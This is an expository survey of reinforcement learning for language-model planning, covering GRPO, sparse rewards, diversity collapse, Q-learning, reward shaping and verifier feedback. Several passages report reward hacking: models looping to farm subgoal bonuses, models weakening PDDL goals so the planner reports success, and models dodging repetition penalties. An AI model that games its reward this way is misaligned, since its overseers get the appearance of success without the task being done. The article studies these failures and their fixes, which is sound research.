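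1. The model writes several plans for the same problem. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the plans differ.
2. A validator gives each plan $i$ a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group. In the formula that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, the result is the plan's *advantage*, where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation:

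$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

4. Training makes every token of a plan more probable if the plan's advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the three-block problem. Five start by taking C off A, and two of those succeed. The other three start by picking up B, and all fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

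Every token in a plan gets the plan's advantage. The three failures that started by taking C off A therefore count against that first step, although there was nothing wrong with it. The two successes that started the same way outweigh them, so the step's total is 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = 1.73. The total for picking up B is −1.73. An outcome reward can thus favour a good step without anyone grading it, as long as plans with that step succeed more often than plans without it.

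### When no attempt succeeds

If all eight plans in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. According to *RewardFlow* (2026), the same happens if they all succeed. If each plan succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent plans succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p$ = 4% and $k$ = 8, this is about 28%, so the model learns nothing from the other 72% of groups.

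| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 4% | 28% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Long plans often start near the top of this table, because errors compound over many steps.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied the extreme case, where the model never earns a reward. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on star graphs with ten arms and ten nodes on each path. The model could write out its reasoning before answering, but it never produced a correct path, and training did not improve it. Picking an arm at random and following it without mistakes would have succeeded one time in ten, so choosing the right arm can't have been the model's only problem.

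The researchers then tried three methods meant for sparse rewards, and all of them failed. One estimates the worth of each step by having the model finish the plan several times from that point. If every continuation fails, every step gets the same low estimate. All the methods worked on small graphs with three arms and three nodes on each path, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. On these graphs, the method that estimates each step's worth needed fewer rounds than ordinary training. The estimates therefore helped, but only when the model already succeeded some of the time.

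When half the training problems were the large graphs and half were easier graphs with five arms and five nodes, the model solved about 85% of the large ones, with no change to the training method. This worked only when the easier problems required the same search. When they had only two arms, the model often checked just two arms of the large graphs. When their paths had only two nodes, it learned to look the goal up in the list and never learned to backtrack.

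Even after successful training, a model can still fail some problems on every attempt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that their best reward-trained Qwen2.5-7B failed all four attempts at 29% of its own training questions, in maths and science. Training on eight times as many questions did not help. Yet when another model criticised its solutions step by step, Qwen corrected its answer to 55% of these questions at least once. It was evidently able to solve many of them, but rarely or never did so on its own.

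### When successes say little about the steps

A model can also learn almost nothing even when it often succeeds. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyse such a case in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The prompt lists the edges of two separate chains of equal length and names a starting node. The model writes one node after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it receives a reward of 1 if that chain contains the starting node.

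A model that moves at random finishes on the correct chain about half the time, so successes are common. But an untrained model will almost certainly jump from one part of the graph to another at some point on a long walk. After that, it is equally likely to finish on either chain, however well it chose its other steps, so the reward is nearly random. If the start is only a step or two from the end, a correct step often leads directly to the reward.

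Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that whether training works for a simplified one-layer transformer depends on how far from the end of the chain the training problems start. If a fixed share of them start close to the end, the network learns to follow edges one by one, and the training time grows with the square of the chain length. The network can then solve problems from any starting point. If every problem starts far from the end, the network barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

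Qwen2.5-3B was also trained to solve systems of equations in which variables depend on each other, with a reward for the final answer and its format. It was tested on problems of difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of the training problems | Correct on difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model in the first row trained only on problems as hard as the test, but it did much worse than the model in the last row, which never trained on a problem that hard. The first model's training had levelled off, so more of it would probably not have helped.

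An outcome reward also doesn't specify how the model should reach the goal. A model that moves back and forth along the right chain before reaching its end gets the same reward as one that goes straight there. In the proof, training still favours the direct route. In a version of the equation task with a single chain of dependencies, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back from the question and then calculated forward. Training may not produce such direct reasoning elsewhere. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that such rewards alone do not ensure that a reader can check the written reasoning, or that the answer depends on it.

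### What rewards add to copied routes

ALPINE showed that networks trained on example routes struggle to join them. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on ALPINE, studied what reinforcement learning changes. They used a one-layer transformer and a random graph with 100 nodes. They first trained the network on ten random routes for each of about 20% of the possible pairs of start and target. They then trained it with rewards on the same pairs and tested it on the rest.

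Their results are easier to follow on a small graph with the edges 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 1 → 3, 3 → 4 and 1 → 5. The target is node 4. Nodes 2 and 3 both lead there, and node 5 is a dead end.

Wang and colleagues assume that the network's choice depends only on the target $t$ and the current node $j$, which roughly matches where the trained networks directed their attention. Supervised training, in which the network learns to predict given routes, then has a simple optimum. The probability of each next node $k$ equals its frequency in the data:

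$$p(k \mid t, j) = \frac{N_{t,j,k}}{\sum_{m} N_{t,j,m}}$$

Here $N_{t,j,k}$ is the number of times training routes to $t$ go from $j$ to $k$. If nine of ten training routes from 1 to 4 go through node 2, the network learns to choose node 2 nine times out of ten, although node 3 is just as good. If the data contain no route to $t$ through $j$, any output fits them equally well.

*Policy gradient* is the basic method underlying GRPO. In its simplest form, it multiplies the training signal from each route by that route's reward, without comparing routes within a group. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed routes contribute nothing, so the method is identical to supervised training on the network's own correct routes.

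The advantage over supervised training must then come from the routes the network samples itself. Sometimes it finds a correct route that the original data lacked, and trains on it. In ALPINE's chain from 1 to 4, the data contained 1 → 2 → 3 and 3 → 4 but never 1 → 2 → 3 → 4. If the network once writes the whole route by chance, it learns from the reward that node 2 leads to 4. In the experiments, more supervised training on the original routes steadily lowered accuracy on the test pairs, while policy gradient raised it.

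### How variety disappears

Wang and colleagues counted how many different correct routes the network wrote in 100 attempts at the same pair. During policy-gradient training, this number kept falling even after the network solved every training pair, until only one route per pair was left. Accuracy on the test pairs eventually fell too.

Suppose the network chooses nodes 2 and 3 equally often and always reaches the target. In one batch of eight routes, five go through node 2. All eight earn the same reward, but because more of them go through node 2, training makes that node slightly more probable. The next batch is as likely to undo this shift as to add to it. However, training does nothing to restore the even split, and over many rounds the network ends up by chance using only one of the two routes.

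This proof applies to the plain method. If the software compares rewards within a group, eight successful attempts all get an advantage of zero, so the drift should stop once every attempt succeeds. Variety can still shrink before then, and in practice it does. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training. Sixteen answers to the same competition problem had an average of 15.6 different openings before training and 3.2 afterwards.

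A common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Wang and colleagues show that training then settles where every next node that keeps any probability has

$$q(k) \propto q_{\text{start}}(k) \, e^{s(k)/\lambda}$$

where $q_{\text{start}}(k)$ is the node's probability in the starting model, $s(k)$ is the chance that a route through $k$ turns out to be valid, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. For the small graph, with made-up starting probabilities and no mistakes after the first step, this gives:

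| Next node from 1 | Starting model | Strong penalty (λ = 0.5) | Weak penalty (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 81% | 86% |
| 3 | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 (dead end) | 30% | 5% | almost 0% |

Node 3 remains possible in both cases, at one sixth of the probability of node 2, as in the starting model. With the strong penalty, however, the network still moves to the dead end one time in twenty. In the experiments too, increasing the penalty gave more variety but lower training accuracy. A penalty therefore suits a starting model that is already fairly good, because it also preserves the model's mistakes.

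### Learning the value of each move

*Q-learning* is an older method, best known from programs that play games. Instead of making successful routes more probable, it estimates a value for every move, namely the reward for the move itself plus the value of the best move after it:

$$Q(j \to k) = r(j \to k) + \max_{m} Q(k \to m)$$

Wang and colleagues first used it with step rewards. A move earned 1 if it arrived at the target and lost 1 if there was no edge for it, so an illegal jump to the target earned 0. In the small graph, with node 4 as the target, the values settle as follows:

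| Move | Edge exists | Target reachable from the new node | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 1 → 3 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 1 → 5 | yes | no | 0 |
| 1 → 4 | no | yes (already there) | 0 |
| 2 → 5 | no | no | −1 |

The values encode which edges exist and which nodes lead to the target, the two facts a route-finder needs. The two good moves also have the same value, so neither displaces the other. On the 100-node graph, this version matched policy gradient on the training pairs and did clearly better on the test pairs. It worked about as well when it learned from the starting model's routes instead of its own. However, it learned more slowly in a further experiment that added new pairs for the reward training.

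With an outcome reward alone, Q-learning fell to almost zero accuracy, even on the training pairs. A move that doesn't reach the target now earns no reward, whether or not its edge exists, so its value is the best value available at the next node. From the dead end at node 5, the network can jump illegally to node 2 without a penalty, which makes node 5 look as good as node 2. A route that includes the jump loses its reward, but the formula assigns that loss only to the last move, the one into the target. In the end, all moves to nodes other than the target have the same value.

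The collapse happens partly because the set-up lets a route continue after an illegal jump. If the software ended the attempt there, the jump would be worth 0 because nothing could follow it, and a reward at the target would be enough to find the right values in the small graph. A validator for Blocksworld could easily end attempts at illegal moves.

Wang and colleagues also turned four-block Blocksworld into a graph, with one node for each of its 73 arrangements. Supervised training failed to learn some of the rarer moves well, policy gradient improved on this, and Q-learning with step rewards recovered nearly all of them. But every pair of arrangements was in the training data, and the researchers checked which moves the network had learned, not how many problems it solved. The network received each arrangement as a single symbol, so it memorised the graph and never had to work out a move's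 effect from its preconditions. The proofs don't cover the different task of a large model that reads new rules in each prompt and reasons in writing.

### Habits that training can build on

If the gain comes from what a model happens to try, two models could respond very differently to the same rewards. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* when they trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

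Both models started with similarly low scores and had the same 250 rounds of training. Qwen's answers grew much longer around round 30, and its accuracy rose to about 60% by the end, while Llama's reached about 30%.

The researchers suspected that the difference lay in four habits, which they had another language model identify in the written reasoning:

- *Verification*: checking an intermediate result.
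- *Backtracking*: giving up an approach that isn't working.
- *Subgoal setting*: breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- *Backward chaining*: working back from the target, for example by looking for a number that divides it.

Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reward training. Even Llama-3.1-70B, a far larger model, rarely backtracked.

To test whether the habits mattered, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used them, a step they call *priming*. After the same reward training, the primed Llama did as well as Qwen. It did equally well when every solution in the priming set was wrong, much as the small model recovered from flawed maths examples once reinforcement learning began. Llama scored only 30% to 35% when primed with empty reasoning or with meaningless filler of the same length,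 so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement.

A final experiment used no Countdown examples. The researchers selected mathematical web pages that showed the four habits, had a model rewrite them as questions with worked answers, and continued Llama's ordinary training on 8.3 million tokens of this text. Reward training then brought Llama to Qwen's level, which it failed to do when Llama had instead trained on the same amount of mathematical text with few signs of the habits.

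When Llama had been primed with all four habits, backtracking and verification increased during reward training, while subgoal setting and backward chaining, the two most closely tied to planning, declined. In Countdown, trying a combination and checking the result takes little effort, so trial and error may work better. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts and just tried one combination after another. Every priming set included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether subgoal setting or backward chaining would have been enough on its own.

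Different habits may help on other tasks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied maths and science problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved only after reward training, and found that verification, backtracking and backward chaining contributed little to solving them.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Priming suggests that rewards strengthen behavior a model already shows occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether rewards do anything more. Yue and colleagues started much of the debate in 2025 by comparing models before and after training, allowing them different numbers of attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but when allowed many attempts, the original models solved as many or more.

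This can happen if training makes the model nearly certain to solve some problems but no longer able to solve others. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts falls from 93% to 50%.

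In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested how much of the gain from reward training comes from a few token choices. The training had raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from the AIME maths competition. They had the original model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, about nine tenths of the gain. When they only forced the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, accuracy rose to 13.2%.

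This is weaker evidence than it seems that the original model could already do nearly everything, because the share of tokens is a poor measure of how much a model has learned about planning. In a star graph, for example, only the first node requires planning. The inserted tokens also changed what the original model wrote next, and its answers became almost twice as long.

The same study provides evidence against the simplest version of the sharpening view, in which training only makes a model's already probable answers more probable. In the study, a sampling method that did this directly raised scores by two to four percentage points on easier maths problems but did not help on the AIME. Using the original model's top choice at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7%.

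Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that improving at single steps can give a model a new ability. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves a five-step problem with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. At 70% per step, this rises to 17%. They used rewards to train models on single operations in four invented systems of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The models found solutions they could not find before, and their accuracy on a problem was closely related to the product of their accuracies on its steps. However, some individual skills got worse.

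Whether the five-step ability is new depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Wang, Li and colleagues regard a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts produce no solution. But a model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. Even if the ability isn't new, going from 0.24% to 17% is a large change for a user who wants one valid plan.

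A stricter test is whether a model can combine steps in a way it never practised. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. The researchers also removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, and the model still learned to use that pattern. Before training, it could write such expressions but hardly ever did so for the puzzles that needed them.

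The model had the most trouble when it had to commit to the start of an expression before working out the rest. In A/(B − C/D), for example, it writes "A divided by" before the part in parentheses. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave answers that divide one number by a combination of three, 61% were correct, compared with 77% when the combination came first. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were closer, at 80% and 83%.

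The clearest evidence for formal planning is less encouraging. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on PDDL problems from ten domains, including Blocksworld. Rewards were too rare for the model to learn from at first, so they started by training it on plans from a classical planner. They then trained it with rewards from a validator, which gave 1 for a valid plan and small bonuses or penalties for some kinds of failure. The share of valid plans on new problems from the ten domains rose from 51.9% to about 80%.

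On two domains absent from training, the model solved none of 500 problems, with or without the reward stage. Its actions there were mostly legal, but it looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So rewards helped it reach goals in familiar domains but didn't give it a method that worked elsewhere. Ten domains and one small model are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves many disguised puzzles that it doesn't identify, though its results don't show how much of that ability came from rewards.

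## Rewarding the steps in between

An outcome reward gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails, and it treats all the steps of an attempt alike. One remedy is a *process reward*, given for an individual step or subgoal. In the path-finding experiments, for example, process rewards made Q-learning work. Researchers have also tried to get more out of the outcome reward by giving some steps more weight than others, or by training again on only the successful attempts.

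### A bonus that pays better than the goal

Suppose C sits on A, and the goal is for the hand to hold A. Three actions are enough: take C off A, put C down and pick up A. "A is clear" is an obvious subgoal, so a trainer might give a reward of 0.1 whenever A becomes clear, in addition to the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

The model can then take C off A, put it back, and take it off again, earning another 0.1 every two actions. Training usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the direct plan earns 0.1 + 0.99² ≈ 1.08, while repeating the loop forever earns 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03. The loop earns more than the direct plan for any bonus above 0.02, and a model that learns this never picks up A. If the software stops each attempt after 20 actions, the plan with the highest reward repeats the loop eight times before finishing.

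*Potential-based reward shaping* removes this incentive. It gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, which says roughly how far along the task is. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, it adds the change in potential to the ordinary reward $r$:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A step forward earns something, and a step back loses it again. When the attempt ends, the potential counts as 0. Without discounting (γ = 1), the three-step plan earns:

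| Action | Potential before | Potential after | Reward at the goal | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take C off A | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Put down C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Pick up A | 2/3 | 0 (end) | 1 | 1/3 |

The total reward is 1, the same as without shaping, but the model gets part of it at every step. Taking C off A and putting it back earns 1/3 and then loses 1/3. If the model gives up after the second action, it has earned 2/3, which it loses at the end of the attempt.

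This works for any plan, because the potentials in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 at the end, shaping changes the value of every plan from the same start by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best plan stays the best even if the potential is badly chosen. A bad choice can still slow training. Because the change is the same for every plan, shaping can't help a method that only compares the total rewards of whole attempts, as basic GRPO does, and can help only if the software credits steps separately.

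Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, prove the general case, following a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues. They also trained controllers for simulated robot arms. The controllers are not language models, but GPT-4o divided each task into subtasks and wrote a program to measure progress. With shaping, the arms succeeded almost every time on two hard tasks where the comparison methods stayed below 15%. When the researchers left out the subtraction and rewarded the arms with the progress score itself at every step, the success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept rising. Presumably an arm could collect a high score repeatedly by staying close to the goal.

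### Milestones for web tasks

Web tasks have no PDDL file from which to calculate progress. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) therefore have a large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the subgoals for their training method, MiRA. If the task is to review the to-do list on GitLab, a site for software projects, and open the first item, the subgoals are to log in, go to the list, review it and open the item.

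Gemini also checks which subgoals an attempt has completed, and the software turns its answers into a progress score for every step. If an attempt completes the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, the score is 1/3 at step 2, 1/2 at step 3 and 2/3 at step 4, then rises evenly to 1 at the end of the attempt. An extra network learns to predict this score, and each step earns a reward proportional to the change in the prediction.

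MiRA lacks the exact guarantee of potential-based shaping, because its predictions keep changing during training and its formula leaves out the discount factor γ. Wang, Gooding and colleagues accept this in exchange for a signal they can learn from data. A separate network, trained only on final success or failure, limits the milestones' influence.

The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 12B and tested it on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on websites built to imitate real ones. WebRL and DigiRL are earlier methods that use an outcome reward.

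| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Example solutions only | 30.9% |
| DigiRL | 33.3% |
| WebRL | 35.1% |
| MiRA | 43.0% |

MiRA completed 13 more tasks than WebRL. The milestones seem to be responsible for this lead, since MiRA without the progress network levelled off at about 35%. Two thirds of the rise from 6.4% to 43.0% reported in the paper's abstract came from the example solutions, before any reward training.

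Outcome reward did just as well on the map tasks, where WebRL solved as many as MiRA, and DigiRL solved one more. WebRL also brought Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from a different family, to 38.8% overall.

MiRA also changed how Gemma failed. After training on examples alone, Gemma got stuck in about 33% of its attempts, often repeating the same actions. With MiRA, it got stuck in about 21%, but it stopped with a wrong answer more often, in about 31% of attempts. Wang, Gooding and colleagues think training teaches models to end attempts even when they are unsure, because successful endings are rewarded so heavily.

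Subgoals also helped without any training. When Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a checklist of subgoals and reviewed it before each action, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. It got stuck less often, but it again stopped with a wrong answer more often.

### Small penalties for bad subgoals

*HIPIF*, by Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), does without a second model. The model being trained sets its own subgoals, decides when each is complete, and then replaces the detailed record of that subgoal with a short summary. Success earns 10 points. Simple rules subtract 0.1 for a step when:

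- the subgoal names no object or place that exists in the environment;
- a subgoal in a successful attempt ended with an error message such as "Nothing happens";
- the same action has led to the same result for the third time within one subgoal;
- the output lacks the required format.

Since the rules only subtract, the model can't collect a bonus by repeating a subgoal. In a group with both successes and failures, a penalty of 0.1 is nearly negligible next to a reward of 10. But the software divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and when every attempt fails, the penalties are the only source of variation. If one step in ten has a penalty in such a group, the advantage is −3 for those steps and +0.33 for the rest, so the model can learn even from a group with no successes.

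Diao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), VirtualHome (also household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). These are the success rates for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subgoals, outcome reward | 73.9% | 46.9% | 43.1% |
| Subgoals and summaries, outcome reward | 90.3% | 57.9% | 57.0% |
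| GiGPO (no subgoals, outcome reward) | 93.8% | 60.9% | 58.1% |
| HIPIF | 96.1% | 63.3% | 64.8% |

Most of the improvement over the first row came from the subgoals and summaries, without rewarding individual steps. On ALFWorld, however, the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from the penalties. Subgoals and summaries raised its score from 87.5% to 91.4%, and the penalties raised it to 99.2%.

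GiGPO does better than the second row on all three benchmarks, although it uses neither subgoals nor step rewards. It compares individual steps across attempts instead of giving every step of an attempt the same advantage. An outcome reward can therefore achieve some of what process rewards do if credit is assigned to individual steps. The two approaches also work together. HIPIF combined with GiGPO reached 98.4% on ALFWorld and 67.4% on ScienceWorld.

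### Weighting steps by the model's uncertainty

Another way to tell steps apart is to look at how certain the model was when it wrote them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, measure this by the *entropy* $H_t$ of step $t$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. They prove that confident choices naturally produce small updates in training, and uncertain ones large updates. Their method, entropy-modulated policy gradients (EMPG), counteracts this by changing the advantage $A$ of an attempt into a separate value for each step:

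$$A_t = A \cdot \frac{e^{-kH_t}}{\text{average of } e^{-kH}} + \zeta\, e^{-k'H_{t+1}}$$

The first term gives confident steps more weight. For example, if a successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and two steps with entropies of 0 and 1, then with $k = 1$ the confident step gets 2.53 and the uncertain one gets 0.93. In a failed attempt, the confident step gets the larger penalty. The second term is a bonus for a step that is followed by a more confident one.

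EMPG is an addition to existing methods. The researchers combined it with GRPO and with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that filters and resamples attempts to get more informative groups. These are the success rates on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| Model and benchmark | GRPO | GRPO + EMPG | DAPO | DAPO + EMPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ALFWorld | 65.6% | 73.7% | 80.8% | 88.1% |
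| Qwen2.5 1.5B, WebShop | 58.2% | 60.8% | 73.2% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ALFWorld | 74.8% | 78.5% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WebShop | 65.6% | 69.3% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

EMPG improved every score, but DAPO alone, which uses only the outcome reward, beat GRPO with EMPG by 7 to 12 points in every comparison. In one case, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, adding EMPG to DAPO barely raised the score.

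### Keeping only the successes

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Policy Optimization*, use the outcome reward only to filter the model's own attempts. Their method, BPO, trains Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. The model first learns from plans and reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. It then trains on harder tasks generated by the teacher model, starting with short ones. Finally, it attempts tasks itself and trains only on the successful attempts.

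The average success rate on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop rose from 44.9% to 80.6% after the first stage, 85.2% after the second and 88.2% after the third. Filtering added 3 of the 43 percentage points gained, and the teachers' data accounts for most of the rest.

The researchers argue that a reward at the end of a long task is too weak for reinforcement learning. On ScienceWorld, GRPO lowered the success rate of their first-stage model from 76.3% to 69.9%, and from 77.7% to 64.4% on the "unseen" part of the benchmark. But their claim can't be true in general, because Diao and colleagues used GRPO to raise a smaller Qwen model from 7.8% to 43.1% on ScienceWorld. The comparison with GRPO also favours BPO, because BPO's final score includes the second stage's extra data.

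Filtering also doesn't really avoid the problem of deciding which steps deserve credit. The model still learns any unnecessary steps in a successful attempt, as it does with the plain policy-gradient method.

### Feedback from a planning solver

A classical planner can provide feedback without subgoals if the model only has to describe the problem, not solve it. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to translate English descriptions of problems into PDDL, without human-written examples. The planner Fast Downward then tries to solve the PDDL problem and reports either success or what went wrong.

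One model plays three roles. As the Actor, it writes the PDDL and receives a reward of 1 for success. As the Judge, it estimates whether the planner will succeed, and this estimate can increase the Actor's reward by as much as 0.3. As the Editor, it makes at most five repairs based on the planner's error messages and loses 0.1 for each.

The danger is that the model writes the goal as well as the rules, so it can earn the reward by making the problem easier. In the three-block problem, it could leave out "B on C". Fast Downward would find a valid four-action plan for "A on B" and report success. The researchers therefore compared the solved problems with the original tasks, in four PlanBench domains:

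| Method (all with Qwen2.5 7B) | Solved | Solved and faithful to the task | Unfaithful share of solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to repair errors, no training | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Trained on planner success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Trained in all three roles | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Training on planner success alone gave the most unfaithful results, and weakened goals were the most common fault. The paper's main comparison is with LLM+P, an earlier method that prompts GPT-4o to write the PDDL. LLM+P solved 35.5%. The first row is a fairer baseline because it uses the same model and has the same access to the planner.

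The reason the Judge helps so much is unclear. It learns only from whether the planner succeeds, and the planner can succeed on the wrong problem. Yet among solved problems, the Judge usually gave faithful versions higher scores, perhaps because unfaithful descriptions tend to look like faulty ones. The evidence for its role is also inconsistent. In one table, the system without the Judge solves no Mystery Blocksworld problems, but in another it solves 13% of them faithfully.

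### Comparing the signals

| Method | Who supplies the subgoals | Cost of the signal | Tests on new kinds of task | If the judge or signal is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A large model writes and checks subgoals; an extra network predicts progress | None reported | Unhelpful steps earn a reward |
| HIPIF | The model itself | Text rules, no extra model | None reported | A sound step loses 0.1 |
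| EMPG | Nobody | Almost none; uses probabilities the model already computes | Better on two outside question sets | Confident mistakes in successful attempts gain weight |
| BPO | Nobody, but teachers write the first plans | Teacher-written data and many attempts | Good results on "unseen" tasks | Useless steps stay in the data |
| Solver feedback | Nobody | Several planner runs per problem | Mixed, mostly good | An easier problem earns the reward |

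Only MiRA comes with a measurement of how reliable its subgoals are. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. Only 60% of the successful attempts had completed every subgoal, because some found another route. The share of subgoals completed predicted success better than whether all of them were completed. Given one successful attempt and one failure, it ranked the success higher about 84% of the time. Wang, Gooding and colleagues reduce the damage from bad subgoals by taking the shaping signal only from attempts that succeeded. But a model that can't reach even the first subgoal gets no extra reward and learns from the outcome alone.

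HIPIF's rules take little compute because they compare text literally, but this can also make them penalize the wrong things. A subgoal that mentions only "the bin" could lose points if the object is named "garbagecan" in the environment. A model could also evade the rule against repetition by declaring a new subgoal, which restarts the count. Diao and colleagues found that doubling the penalty to 0.2 sped up early training but made later results less stable.

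The evidence on new tasks is more limited. In a test of multi-step information searches with Qwen2.5 32B, EMPG raised DAPO's average by 3.1 points on question sets related to the training data and by 3.9 points on two others. Step weighting alone produced the full gain on those two. BPO's filtering stage added about 6 points on the unseen parts of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, more than on the seen parts, but the unseen parts are new tasks within familiar environments.

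The model trained with solver feedback was tested on the problems least like those in its training. It answered 90% of the questions in ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction, compared with 66% for GPT-4o with written reasoning. In trip planning it solved 48%, against 16% for the best GPT-4o method. In calendar scheduling the scores were 40% and 34%, a difference within the margin of error. Zhang, Mao and colleagues give no scores for Qwen before training on these three tests, so it is unclear how much the training helped. The results are still more encouraging than those of Belcamino and colleagues, whose model solved no problems in new domains after training with a validator. However, that model had to find the plans itself, while the solver-trained model could leave the search to Fast Downward in the PlanBench tests.

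## Planning with tools, feedback and outside checkers

A planner or validator can also help a model that has had no special training. The model can propose a complete plan and revise it when a checker reports an error, or translate the problem into PDDL and let a classical planner do the search. It can also act one step at a time and replan from what it observes.

### Three kinds of help with the three-block problem

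In the three-block problem, C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Suppose a model fails to account for C being on A and proposes four actions: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. A validator stops at the third action because A isn't clear, and the software returns this error to the model, which then writes the correct six-action plan. The validator catches every illegal action and every goal fact that a plan fails to achieve. But it can't supply a plan, so the problem stays unsolved if the model never proposes a valid one.

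If the model instead translates the problem into PDDL, the planning software catches misspelt names and missing brackets. It also catches some factual errors. For example, if the model omits the fact that the hand is empty, no action is possible, and the planner reports that there is no plan. But if the model repeats its earlier mistake and writes that C is on the table and A is clear, the planner returns the same four actions that failed before. A validator that uses the model's PDDL accepts them because they solve the problem as the model incorrectly described it.

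A model that acts step by step would pick up B, stack it on C and find that it can't lift A. It would then have to take the tower apart, so it would need ten actions instead of six. Acting this way catches the model's wrong beliefs about the world, even when nobody has an accurate description to give a validator. But the model may discover a mistake only after acting on it. It can undo any action in Blocksworld, but it may not be able to recover a customer's files after deleting them.

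### What remains of the case for verifiers

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument for such combinations in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that language models can't plan or check plans on their own, but are good at suggesting candidates. In their design, a model proposes a plan, outside critics examine it, and the model tries again using their comments. If the critics are reliable, every plan they pass is reliable too, however bad the model is, but the system still depends on the model to find a plan.

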